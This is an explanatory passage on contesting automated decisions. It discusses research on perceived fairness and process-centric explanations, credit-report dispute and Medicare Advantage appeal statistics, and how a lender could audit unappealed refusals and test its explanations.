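*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes an experiment in which the chance to contest a decision made the process seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. The description matches a 2023 study by Mireia Yurrita and others, in which 267 people judged imaginary loan decisions. Explanations made these participants feel better informed. They only read that a person was involved and never saw a reviewer correct a mistake, so the result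 about oversight does not show that human reviewers are useless.

The position paper *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) argues that researchers should stop studying explanations in isolation, because an explanation gives people no voice if they cannot respond to it. The paper also calls for explanations to cover the choices behind a system, such as why its developers used one source of data and left out another.

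This could expose faults that an explanation of a single output would miss. For example, the developers of American software that selected patients for extra care chose to predict costs instead of illness. A patient who knew this could have objected. The idea is still a proposal, and Yurrita and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to work out how to produce such explanations and test whether they help.

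Perceived fairness is also a poor measure of how good an explanation is. A good explanation of a wrong refusal should make the applicant less satisfied with the refusal, because it reveals the mistake. An explanation that makes people equally content with right and wrong refusals would do well in a survey but discourage challenges that ought to succeed. Experiments could test for this by including wrong decisions and measuring who decides to appeal.

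### How often challenges succeed

Figures on appeals against automated decisions are scarce, but two American examples show what happens at different steps. In a 2012 study by the Federal Trade Commission, 1,001 consumers went through their credit reports with the researchers' help and disputed any errors:

| Result | Share of all participants |
|---|---|
| Found a possible error that could affect their credit | 26% |
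| Got a report changed after a dispute | 21% |
| Got a different credit score | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk category | 5% |

About four in five of those who found an error got something changed, which supports the theory that a wrong record is the strongest ground for a challenge. They did this by reading their files, without any explanation of how lenders used them. But only one participant in 20 ended up in a category likely to get them better terms. An explanation could have saved the others some effort by showing which errors mattered.

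The second example comes from Medicare Advantage, the private health plans that many older Americans use. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the plans' refusals to approve treatment in advance, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the decisions appealed, according to the health research organisation KFF. Both people and software made these decisions, so the figures do not measure the errors of any model.

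For every 1,000 refusals, there were 117 appeals and about 96 reversals, and 883 refusals went unchallenged. If the unchallenged refusals had been as likely to be reversed on appeal, there would have been another 721 reversals. The real number is probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. A doctor may also have supplied missing documents on appeal, in which case the first decision was reasonable on the evidence available.

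A high reversal rate among challenged decisions does not show how many of all refusals are wrong. A low rate might mean that the decisions are good or that the reviewers defer to the model. To find out, an organisation has to check some decisions that nobody challenged.

Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, of whom 100 appeal and 40 win. An independent reviewer examines a random 100 of the 900 refusals that were not appealed and finds that 10 were wrong, which suggests about 90 wrong refusals among the 900. If the appeals reviewers made no mistakes, there were about 130 wrong refusals in total, and appeals corrected 40 of them, or about 31%.

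The lender could test its explanations the same way. It could randomly give half its refused applicants the ordinary notice and the other half a notice with a counterfactual and a copy of the relevant records, then compare the share of wrong refusals that each group got reversed. It should also count the hopeless appeals in each group, because explanations might help people recognise a hopeless case before they spend time on an appeal. None of the studies of decision subjects described here measured either result.
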